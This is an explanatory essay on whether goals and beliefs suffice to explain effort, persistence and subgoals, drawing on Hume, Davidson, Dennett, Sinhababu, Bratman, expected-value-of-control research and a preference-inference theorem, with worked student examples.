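# Whether Goals and Beliefs Explain Effort, Subgoals and Sustained Pursuit in Agents

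## What it means to explain an agent by its goals and beliefs

People usually explain someone's actions by what that person wants and how they believe they can get it. A woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain. Philosophers call this the belief-desire model of action, using "desire" for wanting of every sort. The plainer word "goal" serves for most purposes and means a state of affairs that an agent is disposed to bring about. A goal-belief account explains action by goals and beliefs. In *Belief & Desire*, a book-length defence of the model, Petersson (2000) tentatively guesses that at least half of people without philosophical training would roughly agree with it if they had to give an opinion. His evidence comes only from his children, friends and undergraduates.

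The model seems weaker at explaining how hard someone tries, or for how long. Suppose two students, Ruth and Karl, will sit the same statistics exam in three months. Both want to pass, and both correctly believe that the way to pass is to work through the old exam papers. Ruth does this most evenings until the exam, while Karl stops after a week. During that first week, both could have truthfully explained why they were studying by saying that they wanted to pass and that this was how to do it. In the sixth week Karl could still sincerely say that he wants to pass and that working through the old papers is the way to do it, even though he is no longer studying.

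The natural reply is that Karl must have wanted something else more, and this may be correct. The important questions are whether we could always give this kind of reply, and whether it explains anything when our only evidence of the stronger want is that Karl stopped.

### Hume and Davidson

The account goes back to David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. In his view, the prospect of pain or pleasure from something produces an aversion or a liking, which spreads to whatever the person believes to be its causes or effects. Reasoning directs this impulse by finding those connections but does not produce it, which is why Hume called reason "the slave of the passions". A person wants a means only as long as they believe it serves their goal. If Ruth learned that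 her lecturer had dropped the old exam format, she would lose interest in the old papers without any struggle, since she never wanted to do them for their own sake.

In a case like Karl's, Hume would attribute the whole difference between the two students to their desires. He distinguished violent passions from calm ones, such as a general wish for one's own good, which people mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance. He called the victory of calm passions over violent ones strength of mind. He thought a person's character or present mood determines which kind wins, but he did not explain why a calm passion wins in one person and loses in another. He thought this variation makes people's resolutions so hard to judge.

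By the early 1960s many philosophers denied that reasons cause actions. Donald Davidson answered them in a 1963 essay, now the first in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He called the pair of states that explains an action a "primary reason". It consists of a "pro attitude" (his term for desires, urges, moral views, tastes and values) towards actions with a certain property, and a belief that the action, under some description, has that property. A primary reason therefore explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

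Davidson said that a primary reason "rationalises" an action, meaning that it lets an observer see what the agent saw in it. He also made the stronger claim that the primary reason causes the action. His argument concerns what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. Suppose Karl goes to the library on Monday. He wants to revise there and also hopes to run into someone he likes. Either reason would make sense of the trip, but he may have gone only because of the second. A person can have a reason, and do what it favours, without doing it for that reason. Davidson saw no better way to explain this difference than to say that the reason a person acts for causes the action.

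Davidson's opponents objected that causes require laws, and that nobody knows any laws linking wants to actions. Davidson replied that people often know a cause without knowing a law. The hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper may have caused the catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, but nobody should expect a law that links the two events under those descriptions. The causal view won the dispute, and *Reasons, actions, and the will: The fall and rise of causalism*, a later history, credits Davidson with making it so dominant that many now regard it as obvious.

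In his reply, however, Davidson held that generalisations connecting reasons with actions cannot be sharpened into laws that predict actions reliably. The consideration that looks afterwards like *the* reason was one of several at the time, and a predictive theory would have to weigh them against each other. So the 1963 account explains why Ruth opened her books on a given evening once she has done it, but Davidson did not offer it as a way to predict which of Ruth and Karl would study on the fortieth evening.

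Davidson touched on long undertakings only in passing. In driving, or in swimming the Hellespont, he wrote, more or less fixed purposes, standards, desires and habits shape the whole enterprise, while a continuing supply of information lets the agent adjust. Standards and habits are not obviously wants or beliefs, but Davidson let "pro attitude" cover even lifelong character traits, so a philosopher who wanted to explain action only by wants and beliefs could count Ruth's diligence as a pro attitude. Broadening the term makes it harder to find a case that the account fails to cover, so we learn less from the fact that it covers Ruth. Davidson had expected to explain intending in terms of reasons and actions, but he later came to think that intending was the more basic notion.

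### Direction of fit

If an agent's goals and beliefs alone explain what it does, there has to be some way to tell them apart. The usual answer is "direction of fit". The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it with an example that Sobel and Copp repeat in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if they don't match the detective's notes, the notes are wrong. A desire is like the list, and a belief is like the notes. When Karl fails a practice paper, he should give up his belief that he is ready. He can keep his desire to pass, but his grasp of statistics has to change.

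In *Reason and Desire*, Smith (1988) argued that no belief can be a motive, because having a motive involves having a goal, and the world has to fit a goal, whereas a belief has to fit the world. Smith later replaced this metaphor of fit with a definition by function, which Sobel and Copp quote and attack. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception that it is not so, whereas a desire that it be so tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about.

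This makes some perseverance part of what it means to want something. Sobel and Copp object with the case of Sue, who supports the San Francisco 49ers only while they are winning. Her desire that they win disappears when she sees them losing, much as a belief would, but it is surely a desire while it lasts. Karl may be like Sue. If his wish to pass ended with his first bad mark, Smith's test would count against his ever having had the goal, and the two students would turn out not to share one. That would remove the puzzle by definition, without explaining why Ruth's wish survived her bad marks.

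Sobel and Copp also think the test is circular. If the "perception" in it amounts to a belief, the test relies on the notion it was meant to define. If the perception is a mere appearance, people often ignore it, as experienced drivers ignore the puddles they seem to see on a hot road. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, prefers to put the contrast in terms of norms. Petersson suspects that the phrase "direction of fit" owes its appeal to the Humean norm that reason may criticise a person's means but never the ends. People can still tell Karl's goal from his beliefs in practice, but direction of fit does not give them a way to tell a weak goal from a strong one that Karl does little about.

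### The Law of Desire

People want many things at once, so the account also needs a rule for conflicts. Davidson stated one in his essay on weakness of will. If an agent wants to do *x* more than *y* and believes itself free to do either, then it does *x* if it intentionally does one of the two. In 1994 the philosopher Randolph Clarke gave the name "Law of Desire" to the general principle that an agent who acts intentionally does what it most wants to do among the things it believes itself free to do.

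"Most wants" here refers to the strength of the agent's motivation, not to what the agent thinks is best. Davidson imagined lying in bed and concluding that, all things considered, he would do better to stay there than to brush his teeth, but getting up to brush them anyway. The reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent rates highest. It is therefore consistent with the law for Karl to watch football while sincerely judging that he should be revising.

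Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, calls the principle false as it stands but useful as a starting point. He cites Clarke's analogy of two air jets blowing at a ping-pong ball from opposite sides. The ball would normally move away from the stronger jet, but it won't if the table slopes steeply enough towards that jet. Similarly, something other than a desire could help a weaker desire win. Defenders of the principle have tightened it in response to such cases. In the version Barnes defends in *An Argument for the Law of Desire* (2019), agents always act on their strongest "proximal" motivation, meaning their motivation to act now. Barnes grants that Sripada's own theory of willpower would be a counterexample even to this version.

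Because of the word "proximal", the law applies to Ruth separately on each of some ninety evenings. It takes the ranking of her wants that evening as given and connects it with what she does. It doesn't explain why the ranking comes out the same way on nearly all of those evenings, while Karl's reverses on the eighth.

The law also risks being empty. If the only evidence that Karl most wanted to watch football is that he watched it, the law cannot fail and explains nothing. Davidson's remarks on desire suggest a solution, since a desire also shows itself in feelings and in actions other than the one it is supposed to explain. Karl might have turned down a shift at work to see the match, or complained all week about missing the last one. Such evidence would make the claim about his strongest want mean more than that he watched the match.

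### Two readings of "Karl wants to pass"

So far "wants" and "believes" have stood for states inside a person that cause behaviour. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposes another way to understand these words, based on a strategy for prediction that he calls the intentional stance. The observer treats something as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Someone who applied this strategy to Ruth in September would predict that she would use old exam papers in October.

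For Dennett, anything really does have beliefs if treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. Having a particular belief means being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. This test excludes a lectern, even though, as Dennett noted, a lectern behaves exactly like an agent that wants to stay where it is. Describing it that way yields no new predictions, because the observer already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

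For a realist, having a belief is like having a virus: it is a fact about the agent's internal state, and outsiders can make good guesses about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representationalism, a widespread form of realism, holds that believing something involves having a representation with that content in one's head. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that representationalists mistake a simplistic picture of the mind for its actual structure, and he identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think. Petersson's account doesn't require stored sentences either, but it treats desires as real driving forces. That makes it realist in the sense used here, in which attributing goals and beliefs to an agent names inner states that cause what it does.

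Dennett held that the patterns are objectively there, so he did not regard his view as the opposite of realism. He argued that Martians who could compute every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would also have placed the order. He disagreed with strong realists about cases where prediction breaks down. No one, he wrote, is perfectly rational or "invulnerable to fatigue", and when such limits make prediction fail, there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes or wants. A strong realist would say that there is a fact and that the strategy has missed it.

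Jago points out in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that a first-year logic student needs very few beliefs (that one should try to answer the questions, and give the answers one believes true) for the intentional stance to predict an excellent mark. Yet few students get everything right. Dennett advised starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as circumstances dictate, but Jago objects that nobody has a principled method for doing this. The same problem arises with Karl. If he is treated as a rational agent with his goal and beliefs, he should still be working in week six, and the stance provides no rule for how far to lower that expectation.

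Whether goals and beliefs are enough to explain what an agent does is therefore a different question on each reading. Suppose one explanation of Karl's behavior is that he wants to pass less than Ruth does, and another is that he wants it just as much but tires of the work sooner. On the realist reading, these are rival claims about causes, and one can be true and the other false even if both fit everything he has done so far. On the predictive reading, they compete only if they lead to different forecasts, such as whether a cash prize or a fortnight's rest would bring him back to his desk. If their forecasts are all the same, there may be nothing further to find out.

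So a realist asks whether anything besides goals and beliefs helps cause Ruth's behaviour, and could use experiments on people to find out. Someone on the predictive side asks whether attributions of goals and beliefs predict her behaviour as well as a richer description would. An observer can always attribute a weaker desire to pass to Karl once he has stopped, but this doesn't make the predictive question easier to answer in favour of goals and beliefs. As Dennett's lectern example shows, an attribution adjusted afterwards to fit what happened has predicted nothing, so it doesn't count as a success by his standard.

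### Four things to explain

The students differ, or could differ, in four ways. The most obvious is effort, meaning what an agent puts into reaching a goal. Even in the week when both were at their desks, Ruth may have concentrated hard while Karl only skimmed the page. An agent can also want something and make no effort to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire gives the example of Janet, who craves a mango but is not willing to go shopping for one.

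An agent also has subgoals, which are intermediate states it pursues because they lead to a further goal. Ruth splits the syllabus into twelve topics and decides to finish probability before regression, but her desire to pass doesn't itself specify twelve topics. Smith accepts a norm that a person who desires an end, and believes that some action would achieve it, ought to desire that action. He observes that people can break this norm. For example, someone may want to buy a Picasso and believe that the painting in front of him is one, yet have no desire to buy it.

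Sustained pursuit is continuing to work towards a goal over time, despite setbacks, distraction and temptation. It is separate from effort, since a student can work hard for one night or idly for three months. Procedural capacity is the ability to carry something out, which shows in performance and which the person may be unable to put into words. A declarative state is a belief whose content the person can say aloud. Both students can state the rule for conditional probabilities, but perhaps only Ruth has the procedural capacity to use it with ten minutes left in the exam.

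Philosophers and psychologists have taken four main positions on where these things come from:

- Goals and beliefs are enough, because everything else that seems to matter in motivation either reduces to them or, like a mood, is incidental to the explanation.
- Sustained pursuit needs intentions as well, which are commitments that shut out competing options and, in the account that *The will* credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman, hold up to some degree against temptation.
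- Effort is a separate exercise of control, of the kind that Sripada (2020) finds in a person who keeps attending to a boring lecture despite the pull of a phone.
- Skill cannot be reduced to belief, so that two people could agree on every fact about how to do a thing and only one of them be able to do it.

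## The view that goals and beliefs are enough

Philosophers who think goals and beliefs are enough accept that Ruth tries harder than Karl and keeps going for longer, but they deny that explaining this requires any further kind of mental state. On their view, people choose to try hard, just as they choose to take an umbrella, when they want what they think it will bring. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, built motivating reasons from the same kind of desire-belief pair as Davidson's primary reasons. Such a pair could explain both why someone opens a textbook and why they read every page of it twice.

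The case for this view rests largely on simplicity. Everyone already needs wants and beliefs to explain why Ruth opened her books. Petersson argues that anyone who adds something to a theory has to show that it helps. If wants and beliefs also explain how hard and how long Ruth works, the theory doesn't need anything else.

### Choosing how hard to try

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, measures the motivation for an action by multiplying the strength of the desire by how much the person thinks the action would raise the chance of satisfying it. For example, a basketball player who expects to miss still shoots from beyond the halfway line in the last second because they want the points badly and have no better option. When the person also has a conflicting desire, they act only if the motivation in favour is stronger. Most people would rather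 avoid tiring work, which counts against the harder ways of studying.

Decision theory, which some philosophers regard as a theory of means and ends according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, makes it possible to write this as a formula. The agent chooses the level of effort *e* that maximises

*p*(*e*)*V* − *c*(*e*)

where *V* is how much the agent values success, *p*(*e*) is the chance of success it expects from that much effort, and *c*(*e*) is the cost of the effort, on the same scale as *V*.

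Suppose Ruth values passing her exam at 100. She thinks her chance of passing is 0.3 with low effort, 0.6 with medium effort and 0.7 with high effort, and the disutility of the effort is 5, 20 and 45 respectively. Low effort is then worth 30 − 5 = 25 to her, medium effort 60 − 20 = 40, and high effort 70 − 45 = 25, so she should choose medium effort. Moving from medium to high effort would raise her chance of passing by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 to her, but would add 25 in disutility. High effort would be her best choice only if she valued passing at more than 250, so the formula does not imply that people who really want something will try as hard as they can.

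Karl might start from the same numbers as Ruth but differ from her in one respect. The table shows three such differences, each of which makes low effort his best choice.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 25 | **40** | 25 |
| Karl values passing at only 40 | **7** | 4 | −17 |
| Every level of effort costs Karl three times as much | **15** | 0 | −65 |
| Karl thinks medium effort gives him only a 0.35 chance, and high effort 0.4 | **25** | 15 | −5 |

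In the last row, Karl has to be pessimistic about high effort too, because low and high effort would tie at 25 if he doubted only medium effort. This assumption is natural, since someone who thinks steady work barely helps will usually think the same of harder work.

The formula also shows how large each difference must be to change a student's choice. If only one factor differs from Ruth's case, medium effort still beats low effort as long as the student values passing at more than 50, finds effort less than twice as costly as she does, or expects medium effort to succeed more than 45% of the time. A small loss of interest would therefore leave Karl's behaviour unchanged, but a slightly larger one could change it abruptly.

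### Persistence as a lasting goal

Defenders extend the account from one evening to three months by treating persistence as a goal that stays in place while beliefs change. Each evening Ruth still values passing, considers how her last practice paper went, and chooses again. On this account, Karl gave up because his goal weakened or his beliefs changed. He may have done so badly on his first paper that he concluded he couldn't pass with any amount of work he could bear. A student who stops because the university has cancelled the exam shows no lack of perseverance, and the account explains her decision in the same way.

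Delay complicates this, because people can value a reward less the further away it is. Suppose a student values passing at 100 on the day of the exam, but 6% less for each week before it. Thirteen weeks before the exam, passing is worth about 45 to her, and low effort is best. From eleven weeks before, it is worth more than 50, and she should switch to medium effort. Such discounting makes people start slowly and work harder as the date approaches. Karl did the opposite, so a defender of the account needs another explanation for why he stopped.

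Sinhababu offers an explanation that requires no new information. In his example, Susie has decided to leave Robert, who steals her money to buy cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead with her, but when he does, she changes her mind. Sinhababu argues that vivid images of something a person wants make the desire much more powerful. Seeing and hearing Robert strengthens Susie's desire to stay with him, while her desire to keep her money stays as strong as it was. Similarly, Karl can see the football on television but cannot see himself passing in three months.

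Other desires vary with the state of the body. A man who intends to eat three pies in a contest may reconsider as the first one fills him up. Nancy Pelosi's desire for universal health care in America didn't depend on appetite or vivid images, and it survived a series of demoralising setbacks. Sinhababu holds that stable intentions like hers are made of stable desires.

Sinhababu was replying to Bratman, who had argued for intentions partly because people do not keep reopening settled questions. Sinhababu thinks this needs little explanation, because beliefs and other states of mind also tend to stay as they are until something disturbs them. He thinks more explanation is needed for why people rarely form plans that conflict with their existing ones, and he attributes this to their beliefs about what they will do. Ruth doesn't plan to go to a concert on Tuesday because she expects to be studying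 then, just as someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull at that time.

The point about vivid images makes the account easier to test. If it is right, temptations that people can see should break more resolutions than temptations they value equally but only read about, and Karl would do better with the television in another room. The point does less to explain why two students with the same exam and the same television behave differently. Calling Ruth's desire stable explains little unless there is evidence of that stability besides her studying.

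Despite the title of his 2013 paper, Sinhababu does not think the account explains everything. In a comment on his blog, he listed depression, mathematical facts and the formation of the universe as exceptions (Sinhababu, 2010). Depression is an awkward exception for an account of effort, since people who have it often find it hard to make an effort. Psychologists have since tried to explain this difficulty with a theory that has the same form as the students' formula.

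### The expected value of control

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the brain weighs benefits against costs when it decides how much mental effort to make. Their subject was cognitive control, the mechanisms people use to pursue a goal despite distraction or strong habits. Psychologists often study it with the Stroop task, in which a participant sees the word GREEN in red ink and has to name the ink colour. Naming the ink takes control because reading is so automatic that the word interferes.

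On this theory the brain selects a control signal, which has an identity (the task it supports, such as naming colours) and an intensity. The expected value of control, or EVC, for a signal is

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, such as a correct answer or an error. The "state" includes the surroundings, the difficulty of the task and the person's own condition. If success is worth *V* and failure is worth nothing, the equation reduces to the students' formula.

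The theory also covers pursuit over time. The value of an outcome includes both its immediate reward and the discounted value of the best control signal available afterwards, so an evening of dull revision can be worthwhile because of what it makes possible the next day. The brain selects the best signal and maintains it until monitoring detects a change that makes another signal better.

The theory treats effort as a disadvantage because people act as if it is one. Shenhav and colleagues cite experiments in which participants avoided tasks that demanded control, even when this meant delaying a goal or giving up some reward. From this assumption and the equation, they predict that larger rewards should make people exert more control. Greater difficulty can have the same effect, because weak control no longer achieves much, but people should start to give up once extra effort stops helping.

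The part of the theory that concerns beliefs is hard to test, because tasks in which effort achieves less usually pay less too. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, separated the usefulness of effort from the reward. Before each Stroop trial, a cue showed participants whether they could win $0.10 or $1.00, and whether winning would depend on a fast, correct answer or on a weighted coin flip. The experimenters weighted the coin so that, for a given prize, participants could expect the same winnings whether or not their effort mattered.

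Participants worked harder when effort was useful. In the first two experiments, with 21 and 44 people, correct answers came about 15 and 6 milliseconds faster when performance decided the payment, and about 10 and 5 milliseconds faster when the stakes were high. Participants were no less accurate, so they were not simply rushing. Since *p* multiplies *V* in the equation, money should also matter more when performance decides the payment. It did in the second experiment and in a third with 35 people, but the result was inconclusive in the first.

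These effects are small, given that a correct answer in the second experiment typically took around 650 milliseconds. They are still good evidence that people's beliefs about what effort achieves influence how much effort they make, because money and difficulty stayed the same. The experimenters also expected participants' pupils to widen more when reward and efficacy were high, but reward made no difference and the pupils responded less when efficacy was high.

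Later versions of the theory have had to describe effort in more detail. People tend to speed up when they could gain a reward, and to slow down and take more care when they could lose something. A single scale from low to high effort cannot represent this difference, which *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (2021) set out to explain. In the model that *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) uses, people adjust several kinds of control together to earn as much reward as possible per unit of time. By August 2026 psychologists were still debating how a person's sense of control changes effort. According to *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, it might change how people weigh the options, how cautious they are, or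 both.

*Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* (Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to Sinhababu's exception. It adds a term for "belief of control", a person's estimate of how much their efforts affect what happens. One of its models concerns a memory test in which people see a pattern and pick it out from four similar ones a few seconds later. Simulated participants choose how many of the pattern's features to memorise. Memorising each one takes effort, and a participant with a low belief of control expects less benefit from it.

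The same model can represent someone who cares less about being right or who minds mistakes more. Stolicyn and colleagues simulated each change to see whether it could produce the poorer performance earlier studies had found in people with depression. They collected no new data, so the simulations can show what would be enough to cause the problem but not what causes it in patients.

Maramotti, Parr and colleagues (2025) modelled effort with different mathematics. In *Voluntary modulation of mental effort*, they asked twenty volunteers to do the Stroop task, alternating between trying as hard as they could and being as relaxed as they could. They analysed the results with active inference, a framework that represents an agent's preferences as expectations about what it will observe. If active inference turned out to describe people best, the division between goals and beliefs would need revising.

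### An account that can fit any behaviour

The table of Karl's possible reasons also illustrates the main objection to the account, which is that a formula with three adjustable terms does not rule out any behaviour until something fixes their values. An observer who sees only that Karl made little effort can suppose that he values passing less than Ruth does, finds work more burdensome or doubts that it will help. If Karl had worked all night, the observer could have chosen different values that made that his best choice.

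More observations of the same kind may not help. Karl might value passing at 33⅓ and find effort as burdensome as Ruth does, or he might value passing at 100 and find every kind of effort three times as burdensome as she does. The total for each option is three times as large in the second case, so Karl would rank all ways of studying identically in both, and his choices about how to study would never show which case was true.

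Explanations in economics risk being empty in the same way as the Law of Desire. Petersson quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who thought that if economists defined a person's preferences by what that person chooses, and then used those preferences to explain the choice, they would be using the word "preference" as "an elaborate pun".

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what people do and tries to infer what they want. They divided an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. All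 of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes are in the planner. The observer knows the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The very short proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So even an observer who knew what Karl would do in every possible situation could not tell from that alone whether he wanted to pass, to fail or to collect stamps, because each goal would fit his behavior given a strange enough planner. Watching him for longer would not help, since the observer could already predict everything he did.

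The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward, and showed that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. They gave three examples:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
- The agent wants, in each situation, to do exactly what it does there, and it always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
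- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and it always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The argument is that any complete explanation of a policy contains enough information to reconstruct it, so no such explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Each of these three adds only a few short instructions to the policy. The second is the empty form of the Law of Desire.

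Simplicity isn't even enough to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. Reversing the signs of Ruth's numbers gives a student who values passing at −100 and enjoys effort, valuing its three levels at 5, 20 and 45. Her three options are worth −25, −40 and −25. If she always picks the worst option, she too will choose medium effort. Changing every sign takes hardly any extra code, so this description is about as simple as the sensible one.

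The result holds for programming languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program, but someone could invent a language in which it fails. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured, but did not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They argued that a sensible explanation has to specify each human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the sensible one, so an observer needs some other reason to reject it.

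### Narrowing down the explanations

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation or from a preference for simplicity. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption might be that people usually choose means they believe will work, or that a student's liking for money doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday.

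With assumptions like these, experiments can distinguish between explanations that ordinary observation cannot. Suppose Karl's aunt promises him a prize for passing that is worth 30 to him. The Karl who wants to pass only a third as much as Ruth now values passing at 63⅓. That is more than the 50 he needs to switch to medium effort, so he switches. The Karl who minds effort three times as much as Ruth now values passing at 130, but he needs 150, so his effort doesn't change. The prize distinguishes the two cases only if it is worth the same to both Karls. If it were worth 90 to the second Karl, he would switch too.

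Interventions alone therefore do not avoid the theorem's conclusion, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, including one with a prize. Researchers can use interventions to choose between explanations once they have restricted the candidates to a reasonable family. Frömer and colleagues, for example, assumed that participants wanted money and disliked effort, and tested whether beliefs about efficacy also mattered.

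Choosing the wrong family of models can mislead researchers. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) takes issue with an experiment in which researchers thought they had found a new way that people control their decisions, and then used that finding to test theories of what the brain was doing. As the title indicates, a model that misdescribes how people choose can make them look as if they are adjusting their control when they may not be.

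Another reply is to look inside the agent. The theorem is about what we can infer from an agent's policy, and two agents with the same policy may work very differently inside. Petersson argues that predictions from desires depend on this inner structure. He uses Jorge Luis Borges's example of a library containing every possible combination of letters. A book there might begin with several pages of perfect English, but a reader who knew that the letters were there by chance would have no reason to expect the next sentence to make sense. Similarly, we can use Ruth's past evenings to predict her next one only if something in her produced them and is still there.

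Brain recordings provide some evidence of this sort. In their second experiment, Frömer and colleagues measured electrical activity at the scalp. High reward and useful effort each independently increased a signal that peaked within about half a second of the cue. A later signal, just before the coloured word appeared, reflected the two in combination, as the product of *p* and *V* would, though the statistical evidence for this was marginal. Both signals predicted how well the participant would do on that trial. This fits badly with the idea that the participants wanted nothing and just produced fixed responses.

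Shenhav and colleagues attributed the choice of control signal to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain. They cite a study by Sheth and colleagues of patients who had surgery on this region. Before surgery, patients coped better with trials with conflicting responses if the previous trial had also involved conflict, but afterwards they no longer showed this adjustment.

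Other evidence about the region is harder to interpret. Brain scans showed more activity when a conflict followed an easy trial, while recordings from single neurons in the same patients showed more when a conflict followed another conflict. The theory can accommodate both results because it assigns the region two functions, monitoring for conflict and choosing how much control to apply. The results come from different measures, so fitting both is less of a problem for the theory than fitting opposite results on the same measure would be. But Shenhav and colleagues leave it to further research to explain why each measure reflects a different function. Until that is explained, neither pattern is strong evidence for the theory.

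Evidence about mechanisms also depends on assumptions, such as the assumption that a certain signal represents value. But it makes the absurd explanations harder to maintain, because they also have to account for what happens in the brain before the action.

### Whether costs and abilities are goals and beliefs

Suppose researchers managed to measure Karl's *V*, *p* and *c*. *V* is plainly the strength of a goal, but *p* and *c* are less straightforward.

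*p*(*e*) could be the chance Karl expects or his real chance. His choice depends on the chance he expects, which is a belief. Whether he passes depends on his real chance, and so on how good he is at statistics. According to Petersson, someone who desires something will bring it about if they are able to, they believe they are able to, their beliefs about how to do it are correct, and no stronger desire stands in the way. Ability is here a condition for success, not part of what motivates the person. A defender can accept this and say that goals and beliefs explain what Ruth tries to do, while her skill helps explain whether she succeeds. That division is reasonable, but it means that goals and beliefs do not explain her exam result.

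The cost of effort could be at least three things. It might be a dislike of strain, which is a desire, and this is how the account treats it. It might be the value of whatever else Karl could be doing, such as watching football, which also depends on what he wants and believes. Or it might be a limit on how well his brain can sustain control, whatever he feels or thinks about it. If the cost is a dislike, convincing Karl that the next paper will be painless should get him to start it, even if this is untrue. If it is a physical limit, he would start and then falter. Shenhav and colleagues treat the cost as a disutility, something people try to minimise, which favours the first possibility without excluding the others.

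Their theory also separates choosing a control signal (specification) from putting it into effect (regulation), which they assign mainly to another region, the lateral prefrontal cortex. Damage to regulation could leave a person with the right goal, beliefs and choice of effort, but unable to carry out that choice. Another difficulty is that these calculations take place in parts of the brain within a second or so, and Karl may have no opinion about how much control the next word requires. Anyone who counts the theory as a version of the goal-belief account has to count such estimates among Karl's beliefs.

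Smith, who is usually regarded as a leading defender of the account, criticized it in a 2011 chapter, *Beyond Belief and Desire*. He argued that desires and beliefs are not enough to explain even very simple actions. For example, John wants above all to get muscly and is certain that exercise would do it, but he will not exercise unless he puts the desire and the belief together and so comes to want to exercise. Following Carl Hempel, Smith counts the use of this capacity to combine desires and beliefs as a third psychological state alongside them.

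Smith supports this with a variation. John thinks he could get muscly either by exercising a lot, or by exercising less and taking pills, which would be quicker. He takes the pills. If he is fully rational about means and ends, he was picking between two equally good options, and would have exercised a lot if there were no pills. If he tends not to form a desire for the means when the reward is far off, he would have done nothing without them. John's goal, beliefs and action are the same in both cases, but what he would have done without the pills differs. Karl's three months of old exam papers are also a slow method, and he may have the same tendency.

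Smith adds a capacity to pick between options that someone wants equally. In the students' formula, for example, low and medium effort are both worth 10 to a student who values passing at exactly 50. Smith argues that explaining this student's choice by a slight extra desire for one option would only rename the capacity to pick, because the desire would appear only when everything else is equal.

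Sinhababu accommodates the same facts differently, through his definition of intention. It requires a desire and a belief that would set off the action "without further practical reasoning", which excludes people who have both but have not yet connected them. King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, questions how much Sinhababu's theory explains, starting with how desires and beliefs combine. A Humean can answer that desires combine with beliefs by nature, as salt dissolves in water, and that nobody lists the dissolving as a third ingredient. But salt dissolves reliably, while people vary in how reliably they move from wanting an end to wanting the means, and if Smith is right about John, this variation affects what they do.

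Smith's addition is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. Their theorem shows that an observer can't learn anything about an agent's goals from its behaviour without assuming something about its planner. So even someone who explains Karl's behaviour entirely by what he wants and believes has already assumed something about how well he turns wants and beliefs into action.

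## The view that sustained pursuit needs intentions

The capacities that Smith added to goals and beliefs operate when a person is choosing. Bratman argued for adding intentions, which last longer. Once Ruth has decided to study on weekday evenings, her decision continues to shape what she does, and Bratman thought that ordinary desires and beliefs could not explain this. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) called people "planning creatures" and held that their intentions are distinct states of mind. Bratman (1987) developed the idea in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which treats intentions as elements of partial plans.

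### What a decision settles

Suppose two study groups would suit Ruth equally well, one on Tuesdays and one on Thursdays, and she has time for only one. She picks Tuesday. She has learned nothing new about either group and still likes them equally, yet she now turns down a Tuesday shift at work, looks up the Tuesday bus and accepts an invitation for Thursday. Bratman pointed to cases like this, in which people settle on one of several options that are equally attractive given their desires and beliefs. Smith's appeal to a capacity to pick explains Ruth's initial choice, but not why she doesn't pick again every time she thinks about the groups.

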